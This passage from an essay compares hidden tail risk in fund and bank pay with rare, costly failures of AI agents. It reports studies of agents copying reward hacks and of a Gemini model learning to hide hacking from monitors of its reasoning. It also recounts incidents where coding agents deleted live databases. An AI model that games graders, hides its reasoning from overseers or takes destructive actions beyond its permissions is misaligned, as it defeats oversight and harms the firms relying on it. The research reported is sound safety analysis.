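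Lo shows that even a list of a fund's positions may not reveal its tail risk. His second imaginary fund, Capital Decimation Partners II, trades only in ordinary shares. Shares in one company, XYZ, start at $40, and the fund buys more when the price drops and sells when it rises. When XYZ fell from $40.25 to $36.50 in a week, the fund's holding went from 5,850 shares to 33,013. These trades reproduce the results of having sold a two-year put option with a strike price of $25, although they look like a manager hunting for bargains. If the price collapses, the fund will own a great many shares as they lose value.

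An investor might see weekly reports like this for 500 companies. To find the hidden tail risk, the investor would have to work out what the fund will do when prices fall and how much it will then lose, neither of which the current holdings show.

### When reputation is the reward

A manager can have a reason to hide tail risk even without a bonus. Investors move their money to managers with good records, and a larger fund earns larger fees. Makarov and Plantin (2015) model this in *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*. Investors estimate a manager's skill from her returns and give her money until they expect no further gain from adding more. The manager can secretly make trades that earn nothing on average, solely to influence their estimate of her skill.

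In the model, she can choose any pattern of gains and losses for these trades, including ones without a rare disaster. In a simplified version that can be solved completely, her best strategy is to sell insurance against disasters and add random noise to the premiums so that investors can't recognize the trade. This goes further than Oz's example, which shows that hiding tail risk works but leaves open whether another trick would work better.

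A manager is more tempted to take the gamble when she is impatient, because she can fool investors only for a while. The temptation also grows when her skill applies well to a larger fund, since a better reputation is then worth more. It grows again when skilled managers can earn high returns for the risk they take, because good returns then change investors' opinions quickly. The model predicts that "fallen stars", who seemed very promising and then disappointed, will be especially likely to gamble, as they have a reputation to win back and fewer honest ways of doing it.

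Makarov and Plantin's remedy is a long-term contract that pays the manager on a date that depends on her cumulative performance. The amount promised to her changes over time so that it always at least matches what she could earn elsewhere, because otherwise she would leave or renegotiate. The contract relies on her true skill showing in the long run, since gambling distorts her reputation only temporarily.

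This is more optimistic than Foster and Young's result, but compatible with it. Foster and Young looked for a contract that unskilled people would refuse to sign, while Makarov and Plantin want to remove an existing fund manager's reason to gamble. Makarov and Plantin's argument improves on ordinary deferral because a fixed delay of three or five years may end before the track record is informative. But it also requires investors and managers who can wait long enough, which Noe and Young's figure of 38 years suggests may be difficult.

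### What hedge fund investors actually paid

Many hedge funds have a protection called a high-water mark. After a loss, the manager earns no incentive fee until the fund rises above its previous peak. Makarov and Plantin find that a high-water mark doesn't encourage gambling if the amount of money in the fund is fixed, but generally fails to prevent it when investors add money after good results and withdraw it after bad ones.

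*The Performance of Hedge Fund Performance Fees* (Ben-David, Birru and Rossi, 2020) estimates what investors in nearly 6,000 hedge funds paid between 1995 and 2016. The average contract set the incentive fee at 19% of profits, but over the whole period investors paid 49.6% of their combined profits in incentive fees, or $113.3 billion out of $228.2 billion. After both incentive and management fees, they kept about 36 cents of every dollar their money earned above the risk-free rate.

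The largest part of the gap arises because investors owe fees on the funds that gain, with no offset for the funds that lose. If one of an investor's two funds gains $10 million and the other loses $10 million, the investor has made nothing but owes the first manager about $2 million. In 2008 the funds lost $147.1 billion before fees, and their investors still paid $4.4 billion in incentive fees. The lack of an offset raised the overall rate from 19% to 34.5%.

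Most of the rest came from money that left funds after losses. Investors who withdrew gave up the right to earn back their losses without paying new incentive fees, which added 8.4 points. Fund closures added another 5.4 points, and the remainder came from losses that investors had not yet recovered when the data ended.

Ben-David and colleagues' figures show that the contract rewards Oz's kind of behavior in practice. The fees managers kept on profits later wiped out by losses had little to do with a fund's lifetime performance, and were slightly higher in funds that lost money over their whole lives. But the figures don't show how many managers are like Oz. Two honest funds with ordinary ups and downs would produce the effect in the two-fund example, and bad luck could also explain the fees managers kept before closing a losing fund.

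Evidence that managers use hidden tail risk is more indirect. Foster and Young cite Agarwal and Naik's finding that the returns of many hedge funds resemble those from selling put options, but they point out that this doesn't prove the managers meant to game their fees. Makarov and Plantin cite Jiang and Kelly, who found that a significant number of hedge funds are exposed to tail risk.

*Outcomes, Risk Taking and Incentives* (Bienz, Bonelli and colleagues, 2025) found that when fund managers in Norway could earn larger bonuses for meeting numerical targets, their year-end results on those targets improved. One target was the information ratio, which is a fund's average gain over its benchmark divided by the volatility of that gain. Selling options that pay out in rare disasters can also raise this ratio, so a higher ratio may reflect hidden tail risk.

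*Relative Performance Evaluation for Asset Managers* (Grégoire and Sotes-Paladino, 2025) found that mutual fund managers with stronger short-term incentives strayed further from their benchmarks, and that long-term incentives weakened this effect. This supports the general idea behind deferring pay. But departing from a benchmark is an ordinary risk that shows up in the results, and a manager can take a lot of it without taking any hidden tail risk.

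### Bankers' pay and the 2008 crisis

Banks are a better place to look for tail risk because the tail event happened in 2008. *How are Bankers Paid?* (Bennett, Gopalan and Thakor, 2021) examined the pay of US bank chief executives from 2006 to 2018. Banks had higher tail risk when their chief executives' pay depended more on performance measured over less than a year. The theory predicts this, because a disaster is less likely to occur within a shorter period.

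The same study found lower tail risk at banks that tied pay more closely to return on equity (profit divided by the owners' capital) and return on assets (profit divided by everything the bank owns). This is harder to reconcile with an earlier paper by the same researchers, *The Structure of Banker's Pay* (Bennett, Gopalan and Thakor, 2016), which warned that return-on-equity targets could encourage borrowing, because a bank that uses less of its own capital can report a higher return on it. The period over which a bank measures performance may matter more than which measure it uses. Bennett and colleagues describe their results only as correlations. A bank that already runs large risks might choose short-term pay, or attract executives who like both.

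The same doubt applies to contracts that explicitly reward caution. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Pay for Prudence* (2023), banks whose pay contracts set out detailed, concrete terms on prudence had lower tail risk and fewer bad loans, without being significantly less profitable. The terms may make bankers more careful, or banks that are already careful may be more likely to adopt them.

The best-known evidence against blaming pay for the 2008 crisis comes from a 2011 paper by Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz. They found that bank chief executives lost large amounts of money as their own shares and options fell in value. They found no evidence that banks did better in the crisis if their chief executives' interests were closer to those of shareholders. They concluded that chief executives' incentives could not be blamed for the crisis.

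The executives' losses count against the idea that they knew a crash was coming and expected to escape it, but they are weaker evidence against the theory of hidden tail risk. A manager with a stake in Oz's fund also loses heavily when the fund collapses, yet the gamble could still have been worth taking at the start. The finding about shareholders' interests is consistent with Foster and Young's prediction that an ownership stake would do little to prevent such gambles. Shareholders themselves may want a bank to take tail risks if they expect depositors or taxpayers to bear part of the loss.

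Other studies of the period disagree, according to the review of evidence in *Deregulating Banker Pay* (De Angelis, Doshi and colleagues, 2026). Kolasinski and Yang found that financial firms held more subprime mortgages, and were more likely to get into distress, if their chief executives could cash in their shares and options sooner. But Erel and colleagues found no connection between chief executives' incentives and banks' holdings of highly rated mortgage securities, which turned out to be a major source of hidden tail risk.

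Deferring bonuses has had one fairly direct test. From 2011, European rules required banks to hold back at least 40% of their key risk takers' bonuses for three to five years, and Britain adopted its own version. Kleymenova and Tuna found that British banks' contribution to risk in the financial system then fell compared with other British companies, but not compared with banks in the European Union or the United States. Regulators everywhere were tightening banking rules at the time, so it is hard to say what deferral itself achieved.

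### The end of the UK bonus cap

A change in the law can give better evidence than comparing banks that chose their own pay. From 2014 the European Union capped bank risk takers' bonuses at 100% of their fixed pay, or 200% with shareholders' approval. The cap mattered most in Britain, where bonuses had averaged two to two and a half times fixed pay in 2011. The British government announced in September 2022 that it would abolish the cap, and regulators did so in October 2023, while the European Union kept it.

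De Angelis and colleagues compared British and EU banks from 2021 to 2025 and found that pay at the British banks changed quickly. Compared with their EU counterparts, top managers there received about 32% more variable pay and 15% less fixed pay, and their total pay rose by about 19%. If larger bonuses lead to hidden tail risk, that risk should have increased at the British banks.

The study found no significant increase in measures that included the price of credit default swaps, which insure lenders against a bank's failure, and the size of the worst falls in banks' share prices. But beta, which measures how strongly a bank's shares move with the whole market, rose by 15% to 22% of its average. British banks also borrowed more relative to their own capital.

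De Angelis and colleagues offer two explanations for the missing tail risk. Stricter capital rules and supervision since 2008 may prevent bankers from taking such risks, whatever their pay. Or the risk may take time to appear. They see weak signs of this in the price of shorter-term default insurance, which began to rise in early 2025. They think beta is higher because larger bonuses encourage managers to take more market risk in particular. Managers can protect their own wealth against a general market fall by trading in the market as a whole, but not against trouble at their own bank.

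The share-price measures are a poor test of the theory because they use the worst 5% of trading days over the previous twelve months, so they miss losses that haven't happened yet. Default insurance is better evidence because its price reflects what investors think could happen. But investors can't price a risk they don't know about, and they may expect the government to rescue a large bank before its lenders lose anything.

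The sample is also small, with default-insurance prices for 16 British banks and share prices for only six. The government announced the end of the cap in a budget that threw British markets into turmoil, although the rise in beta lasted much longer than the turmoil. In an earlier study, Colonnello and colleagues found that EU banks became riskier compared with US banks when the cap came in, the opposite of what regulators intended. De Angelis and colleagues think other events of the time, such as the aftermath of the euro crisis, may explain that result.

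The higher beta and borrowing matter more than the headline about tail risk suggests. A bank with less capital of its own and shares that move more with the market is likely to suffer more in a general crash, when other banks are suffering too. Unlike Oz's risk, this one is fairly visible to regulators in the accounts. The higher beta and borrowing still suggest that bankers took more of the kind of risk that the new rules allowed.

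The theoretical link between pay and hidden tail risk is therefore strong. If pay depends only on observed performance and nobody can see the positions, people without skill can earn large rewards by taking on hidden tail risk, and the usual pay reforms don't prevent this. But Foster and Young say their theorem doesn't predict how much hidden tail risk managers will take, which depends on their appetite for risk, their other wealth and the competition for clients.

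The measured link between pay for observed results and hidden tail risk is only moderate. People respond to the targets in their contracts, and short-term pay is correlated with tail risk at banks, but no study has convincingly shown that changing pay caused a large change in hidden tail risk. Part of the reason is the peso problem, in which a rare loss may not occur during the period observed, so researchers can miss the risk just as investors do.

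## Do AI systems produce steady gains and rare large losses?

The lessons from finance apply to AI only if real AI systems have results like Agent T's. A fund manager can get such results deliberately by selling options, but an AI agent would more likely get them by accident, through how developers train it and firms use it.

Four mechanisms could cause AI agents to produce steady gains and rare large losses. An agent may fail only on very rare inputs. Many of its decisions may go wrong together. Its permissions may be so broad that a small mistake becomes expensive. Its training may have removed visible faults but left others. The evidence ranges from large experiments to one student's simulation, and none of it measures how much money deployed agents lose.

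### Rare inputs

A developer may test a system on a million inputs before customers use it billions of times. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes a hypothetical chat model that is likely to give in to an improper request on only one in every hundred million prompts. A test of a million prompts would have about a 1% chance of including even one such prompt, while ten billion uses would include about a hundred.

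Suppose 10,000 customers share those ten billion uses equally over a year. The failure then happens about twice a week across all customers, but roughly 9,900 never encounter it and could truthfully recommend the product. Only the vendor could work out the real rate, and only if the affected customers notice the failure and report it.

This example is hypothetical, but Schwarzer and Niekum also ran an experiment on real prompts. They took prompts labeled toxic from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots, and scored each one by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They then used the highest scores in a small sample to forecast the highest scores in a larger set. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. So the worst cases in use can be worse than a sample suggests, at least for this behavior. An offensive first word is much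 less serious than a $5 million loss, though, and a rare failure counts as a tail event only if it causes a loss.

Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Assured Autonomy* that the stakes are often highest on rare inputs. Hospitals, power grids and supply chains get into serious trouble when demand surges, several disruptions coincide or sensors degrade. Those conditions are unusual, and the paper argues that standard training rewards a generative model for matching typical cases and smooths over the unusual ones. A model would then be weakest when its mistakes do the most harm. This conclusion is an inference from how such models learn, without measurements of losses to support it.

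In December 2025 a US regulator disclosed that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had issued a recall over a software fault that could make its cars pass stopped school buses. Most miles of driving involve no stopped school bus, so a car with this fault could still drive well nearly all the time.

Calculations like the one about ten billion uses also treat inputs as random draws, which understates Agent T's risk. A forger who discovers an invoice that fools the agent will send more like it and may tell other forgers, so an input that almost never occurs by chance can become common.

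### Shared errors

An agent's errors may also come in clusters. Suppose an agent makes *n* decisions and gets each one wrong with probability *p*. Let *L* be the number of errors, and let *ρ* be the correlation between the errors in any two decisions. It is 0 if the errors are independent, and 1 if the decisions are always right together or wrong together. The variance of *L*, which is the square of its standard deviation, is

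Var(*L*) = *n* · *p*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

The formula follows from the variance of a total, which is the sum of the separate variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair of decisions. Each of the *n* decisions has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and each of the *n*(*n* − 1) pairs has covariance *ρp*(1 − *p*).

An agent that makes 1,000 decisions a day with a 1% error rate makes 10 errors a day on average, whether or not the errors are correlated. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is about 3, so nearly every day has between 4 and 16 errors. If the correlation between errors is only 0.1, the standard deviation is 32.

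A standard deviation larger than the mean suggests that errors are spread unevenly across days. With a correlation of 0.1, for example, the agent could make no errors on ten days out of eleven and about 109 on the other. A ten-day pilot of this agent would show a perfect record 38% of the time, while the same pilot of an agent with independent errors would show about a hundred errors. Most buyers would choose the agent with the perfect record, even though the two are equally accurate in the long run.

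Clustering doesn't change the average number of errors, so it does no harm by itself if every error costs the same. It does harm when a firm can cope with a few errors but not with many. If the firm's staff can find and correct 20 errors a day, they will almost always keep up with the agent whose errors are independent. On the clustered agent's bad day, 89 errors go uncorrected.

Failures of AI agents are likely to cluster because every copy of an agent has the same bad habits, whereas human clerks' habits differ from person to person. Ordinary software has already failed in this way. In July 2024, a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, at an estimated cost of $5.4 billion to the Fortune 500 companies.

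*The Flattening* (Hatmi, 2026) recounts the CrowdStrike case and applies the variance formula to organizations whose employees all consult the same AI. Hatmi, a mathematics student at Cambridge, wrote the essay for a risk-management prize. Hatmi worries that human checking won't make the employees' errors less correlated, because people defer to the AI. In a preprint the essay cites, 1,372 participants followed an AI's wrong recommendations about 80% of the time.

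Hatmi then simulates an organization of 200 employees. In 92% of quarters, conditions are stable and the AI is reliable on a wide range of tasks. In the other 8%, a shock hits the organization and the AI becomes reliable on fewer tasks at the same time. Compared with the same organization without AI, average errors fall by 38% and productivity rises by 54%, but the worst quarterly losses rise by 56%. A manager would have a 72% chance of going a year without a shock, and in such a year would see only the improvement.

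These percentages come from a simulation with assumed parameters. The 8% is based on the rate at which large IT projects fail catastrophically, which may have little to do with AI. The AI gets worse in a crisis because Hatmi built the simulation that way. Hatmi calls it a "stress test, not a forecast" and admits that it shows only that the pattern can arise. Hatmi also admits that the simulation treats copying as always harmful, though other researchers have found that people who influence one another can become more accurate. Hatmi maintains that all the simulation's limits lead it to understate the risk. That is hard to accept for this limit, because the simulated losses would be too high if some copying helped.

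Unlike with Agent T, errors in the main simulation fall on average even with the crisis quarters included, so an organization that can survive those quarters may be right to use the AI. A variant with highly skilled employees is closer to Agent T. Outside the AI's range, these employees would be right about 80% of the time on their own and the AI is right 55% of the time, but most of them follow it anyway. Average errors rise by 23%, but the organization still appears 18% more productive.

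An experiment supports part of this. As Hatmi recounts, Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. AI improved the quality of their work by 40% on tasks where it was reliable, but lowered their performance by 19 percentage points on tasks where it wasn't. These losses were neither rare nor ruinous. But a firm that had used AI only on the first kind of task would have had an excellent record and no warning of the losses on the second, like the economists who had data from only one interest-rate regime.

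### Cheating that spreads between agents

*ρ* is fixed in the formula, but in practice it may depend on whether agents can see one another's work. Firms increasingly put agents in teams where they can.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the tests was faulty and would reject correct code. The agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat by writing code just to pass the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

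When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then gave agents a shared file of their teammates' submissions, each labeled with whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents who saw a cheat labeled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Vaid added an AI reviewer that read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. But 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the file also cheated, although nearly all of them saw it labeled "rejected". The file still contained working code for passing the test. Warnings from honest agents helped more, but most agents still cheated if the system had already accepted a teammate's cheat.

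Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each and let every agent see the work of six neighbors. The share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for agents without one.

This is the strongest experimental evidence for shared errors among AI agents, because Vaid changed what the agents saw and kept the models the same. A buyer who tests agents one at a time would get a reasonable estimate of *p* for an agent working alone but no information about *ρ*.

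Vaid's results support only limited conclusions. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and breaking a rule in a programming exercise harms nobody. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a different experiment, however, agents that had seen an accepted cheat were much more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation.

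The models also differed widely. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, which suggests that models can avoid copying cheats. But a good result in one setting may not transfer to another. Vaid notes that other researchers found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI rival.

### Wide permissions

The damage from a mistake depends heavily on what the agent has permission to do. A wrong command that does nothing when the agent can only read files can shut a company down when the agent has an administrator's password. The evidence on this comes from incidents.

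In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit when it deleted a live database, Fortune (2025) reported, based on Lemkin's posts. This happened during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any changes but evidently left the agent able to delete data. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

A better-documented case followed in April 2026 at PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's production database in a single call to its cloud provider, Railway. The call also deleted the backups, because Railway stored them in the same place as the data. PocketOS had a 30-hour outage, and the newest backup it could find was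 three months old.

In Railway's post about the cause, Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote that the agent found a long-lived access token on disk and used it to call an old interface meant for automated scripts. Customers who deleted data through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the interface the agent used deleted data immediately, with no undo option. Railway later recovered the data and added the 48-hour delay to that interface as well. Tom's Hardware read the post as an admission that Railway was partly to blame.

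The company seemed to have lost three months of records, but the incident ended as an outage of a little over a day. The agent's mistake would have been the same if the records had been lost permanently. The size of the loss depended on where Railway kept the backups, whether it could recover deleted data, and how long a token stayed valid. Tests of the model's accuracy would not have covered any of these factors.

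The companies involved don't always agree that AI was the cause. In February 2026 Reuters relayed a Financial Times report that a system used by customers of Amazon's cloud business had gone down for 13 hours the previous December. Engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make some changes, and it had reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

Amazon disputed this account and blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role with "broader permissions than expected". Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

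Amazon's explanation fits the idea of wide permissions very well. If the engineer's role had been as narrow as Amazon expected, Kiro's decision would presumably have had little effect. Amazon also argues that the same thing could have happened with any other tool, or by hand, which is a fair objection to calling this a danger of AI in particular. Answering it would require comparing how often agents and engineers with the same permissions make destructive mistakes, and a handful of incidents isn't enough for that. Incidents also reach the news because they are dramatic, so they show that an agent can do this kind of damage but not how often it happens.

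In the running example, Agent T's bad month costs $5 million only because the firm permits T to pay out that much without anyone's approval. Suppose T needed a person's approval for any payments to new suppliers beyond the first $500,000 each month, and that person always spotted the forgeries. The loss would then be at most $500,000, and the expected loss at most $5,000 a month. With the same error rate as before, T would be worth at least $115,000 a month, minus the cost of the approvals, and could easily be a better choice than S.

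### Training that hides faults

Developers can train their models only against the faults they detect. If a fault has both a visible sign and a harmful effect, training may remove the sign and leave the effect.

One example comes from a Google training run. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of trouble. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google penalized the model for taking shortcuts and mistakenly applied the penalty to its written reasoning. The model could then avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by not mentioning them.

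According to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), features of the model's solutions that Google associates with reward hacking became 26% more common over the course of training. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, so someone who judged the model by its reasoning would have concluded that it was improving quickly. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number it failed to mention roughly quadrupled.

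Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports the view that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in the first one. The two runs work much like an experiment, although nobody planned them as one. The comparison was small, and Google did not release the model.

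Other researchers have produced the same effect on purpose. Vaid cites work by Baker and colleagues, who rewarded agents in training for reasoning that passed a monitor's check. Under strong training pressure, the agents kept hacking and wrote reasoning that concealed it. Google's episode is a reason not to train on a model's reasoning, but that may not be enough. Vaid also cites a study by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues in which concealment appeared even though the penalty applied only to the model's final actions.

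None of this shows that hidden faults are more harmful than visible ones. A hidden shortcut on a coding exercise does no more damage than an open one. But the developer misses the warning that an open shortcut would have given, so a harmful fault of the same kind would be more likely to reach customers.

Ordinary repairs can have a similar result without any concealment. Suppose an agent has 100 faults that each affect one task in a thousand and cost $20 each time, plus one fault that affects one task in a million and costs $5 million. A test of 10,000 tasks will reveal nearly all the common faults but has only a 1% chance of revealing the rare one. If the agent handles 10,000 tasks a month, fixing the faults found in the test reduces its errors from about 1,000 a month to almost none, but reduces its expected monthly loss only from $70,000 to $50,000. The repairs were worth making, but they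 also made an agent that nobody would have trusted with large payments look ready to handle them. A model that detects when it is being tested could look even better.

### Small failures and missing data

One can accept all four mechanisms and still doubt that Agent T resembles real AI systems. Most of the AI failures people encounter are frequent, small and easy to see, such as a wrong date, an invented reference or code that won't run. Any decent pilot would reveal them. If these failures account for most of the money that AI loses, comparing average results is a sensible way to choose between agents, and finance's experience with hidden tail risk is of little use.

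The latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are also far less likely than earlier models to cheat on complex tasks, according to a report covered by Cawley (2026) in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. If the warning in the article's title is right, it is also partly good news, because small, visible cheating would be an early sign of larger trouble and the tail risk would not be completely hidden.

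If better training cut Agent T's monthly chance of disaster from 1% to 0.3% and nothing else changed, T would become the better choice. But firms tend to give more authority to agents that make fewer mistakes. If the firm let T handle payments four times as large, the possible loss would rise to $20 million and the expected loss to $60,000 a month, more than before the improvement. The firm would also be less likely to discover the risk, since T would now have about a 90% chance of going three years without a loss.

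We can't yet tell which of these pictures is closer to the truth, because no dataset shows the distribution of losses from AI systems in use. For many risks, the best substitute is expert opinion. The 272 experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, assuming that organizations and governments carry on as they are. A catastrophe meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues state that these estimates summarize beliefs, not real-world frequencies. The estimates also cover society-wide dangers, such as weapons and the concentration of power, which are very different from a single firm's ordinary financial losses.

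A useful dataset would have to include the months when nothing went wrong. It would also need to record how many agents were in use, what each was allowed to do, how many tasks each performed, and what every failure cost, including those that never made the news. Vendors can count the tasks, but the losses mostly fall on their customers, who have little reason to publish them.

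## How does an organization come to prefer the riskier AI system?

An organization can end up with Agent T just by comparing results and keeping whatever worked, even if nobody inside it likes risk and nobody outside it is cheating.

Suppose 100 firms each run Agents S and T side by side for a year and then keep the one that saved more. If T's losses at different firms are independent, about 89 firms will have no loss, see that T saved $240,000 more, and choose it. The other 11 or so will each have lost at least $5 million and will choose S. Every firm makes the choice its own data supports, but the 89 that choose T will together lose about $32 million a year on average compared with choosing S.

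The 11 firms that have a loss during the trial can tell the others what went wrong. If all copies of T fail together, there is an 89% chance that no firm has a loss during the trial and all 100 choose T, and an 11% chance that every firm has a loss and none chooses T. The average number of buyers is the same as before, but the first loss now usually comes after every firm has bought T, and it costs them $500 million in a single month.

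Losses won't necessarily correct the mistake over time. A firm that loses $5 million will probably drop T, but firms that use S keep hearing about the extra $240,000 a year. Suppose a quarter of S's users repeat the one-year trial each year, and every T user that has a loss goes back to S. In the long run, about two thirds of the firms will be using T at any given time. The share stays there because each firm goes by its own latest results and forgets the rest.

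### Learning from experience

Real managers don't follow such a mechanical rule, but experiments suggest that they may not do much better. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students at the Technion in Israel choices between pairs of gambles. Half read the odds. The other half saw two buttons on a screen, and each click drew a random result. They could click as often as they liked before choosing which button to play for real money.

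In the pair most like S and T, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss was slightly better, since the gamble lost 3.2 points on average. Of the students who read the odds, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with only 28% of those who learned by clicking.

Small samples explain much of the difference. The students typically clicked about 15 times per problem, or around seven times per button, so many of them rarely or never saw the big loss. In the group that learned by clicking, 12 of 25 students saw it less often than its odds implied, and all 12 chose the gamble, compared with six of the other 13. Recent results also counted for more. Across all the problems, the second half of a student's clicks predicted 75% of final choices, while the first half predicted 59%.

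Psychologists disagree about what this means. Fox and Hadar objected that the students may have judged their samples accurately but drawn unrepresentative ones, so statistics would explain the result without a new theory of choice. Barron and Ursino (2013) argue in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* that people give rare events too little weight even after allowing for sampling error.

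Whether the cause is sampling error or a tendency to overweight recent results hardly matters for a firm with a clean record, because it has no loss to weigh, but it matters more for a firm that has already had one. If sampling error is the whole problem, that firm now has the missing evidence and should use it. If recent results outweigh older ones, a firm that lost $5 million four years ago may be ready to try T again.

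The students who read the odds seemed to make the opposite mistake. Hertwig and colleagues point out that people who read a description of a gamble usually choose as if rare events were more likely than they are. A manager who reads "1% a month, $5 million" would probably reject T, and might do so even at 0.3%, when T is the better choice. So the same manager could give too little weight to the risk of an agent she has used for two years and too much to the risk of one she has only read about.

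### Copying and promoting the winners

Five years after the trial, 55% of T's users, or about 49 of the original 89, still have a clean record. Each of them has saved $7.2 million, compared with $6 million for a firm that chose S. If nobody has switched, these 49 firms rank highest in savings among all 100 firms, and the 40 lowest-ranked firms also use T. A consultant who studied the top quarter to learn what successful firms do would see only T, even though every firm that had a failure is still in business and willing to talk.

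The same thing can happen to people inside a firm. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004) describes Jerker Denrell's research on how organizations "undersample" failure, or see too little of it. Organizations promote managers with good results and get rid of those with bad ones. Ambitious juniors then copy the people at the top, and may take ill-advised risks that others also took without getting promoted.

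Suppose ten of a firm's 20 department managers choose T and the other ten choose S. After three years, about seven of the T managers will have had no loss and will have saved $4.32 million each. Every S manager will have saved $3.6 million. If the firm promotes its five best performers, all five will almost certainly be T managers, and each may then choose agents for several departments.

People seem to reward this kind of success readily. In *Bold or reckless*, a study of imagined workplace situations, participants compared an employee whose risk had paid off with one who had avoided the risk. On a scale where 50% meant equal prospects, they rated the successful risk taker's chance of promotion at 79% on average. This suggests that few people would penalize a manager with good numbers for T's hidden odds. It doesn't show that firms promote the wrong people, because the colleagues were fictional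 and a successful gamble can be a sign of real ability.

Managers also change jobs. One who chooses T and leaves after three years has a 70% chance of doing so before the first loss. The successor then inherits an agent with a clean three-year record and may appear to have caused the loss when it occurs.

### Near misses and quiet years

A firm can get some warning before a loss. Suppose T prepares a payment to a forged supplier, and a clerk stops it only because she happens to know the real supplier's owner. A firm that records only losses will record nothing unusual that month. If luck of this kind stops four forgeries for every one that gets through, T has a near miss in about 4% of months and a loss in 1%. Over two years, the firm has a 62% chance of at least one near miss and only a 21% chance of a loss. Each near miss should alarm the firm about as much as losing $1 million, because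 one forgery in five gets through and costs $5 million.

People tend to treat near misses as signs of safety. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, but significantly differently after a failure. In further experiments, people who knew about a near miss felt safer and were more likely to choose a risky option.

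Feeling safer after surviving a danger can be reasonable, since survival is some evidence that the danger is small. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation but concluded that people felt less at risk without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. Coin tosses are a clearer test because past luck gives no information about the next toss. In *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events*, participants guessed five tosses and then chose a bet on five more. The bets ranged from a guaranteed 25 cents to $8 for getting all five right. The first experiment, which used a cruder measure, found no effect of past luck, but in three later experiments people who had guessed well by luck chose riskier bets.

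The best-known real example comes from the space shuttle. Foam debris regularly struck shuttles during launch, and Dillon and Tinsley's summary in *Management Insights* (2008) suggests that NASA's engineers and managers became less worried with each successful mission. In 2003, foam caused the loss of Columbia. According to Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), people take more risk after a near miss if they see it as a disaster that didn't happen, but take more care if they see it as one that almost happened.

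The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar process in the 1986 loss of the shuttle Challenger, when rubber seals in its booster rockets failed in cold weather. She called this process the "normalization of deviance", in which an organization comes to accept a fault as normal because it has not yet caused harm. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that a few engineers repeatedly warned against launching in temperatures below those the rockets were designed for. Pressure at NASA and its contractor kept those warnings from stopping the launch.

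A firm could drift in the same way with Agent T. Suppose it starts carefully, with the $500,000 monthly limit on unapproved payments to new suppliers, and pays $10,000 a month for a person to approve the rest. T is then worth at least $105,000 a month and is better than S. After a year the firm has spent $120,000 on the approver, who has an 89% chance of having caught nothing. A manager looking for savings removes the approvals. Recorded savings, which also rose when the firm adopted T with the limit, rise by another $10,000 a month, but T's true value falls to $70,000 a month.

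### The pressures that keep warnings quiet

Kroll and colleagues argue that the danger behind drift usually isn't a surprise. They reviewed studies of disasters in aerospace, nuclear power, banking and other fields, and conclude that people often knew of the hazards beforehand, but social, political and economic pressures kept organizations from acting. This challenges the picture of Agent T as a system whose risk nobody knows about, since someone in the accounts department may know that forged invoices get through.

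One example is Silicon Valley Bank, whose risk department correctly found in an internal stress test that rising interest rates could badly hurt the bank's bonds. Because the bank wanted growth, the department responded by changing core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss as rates rose, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank collapsed.

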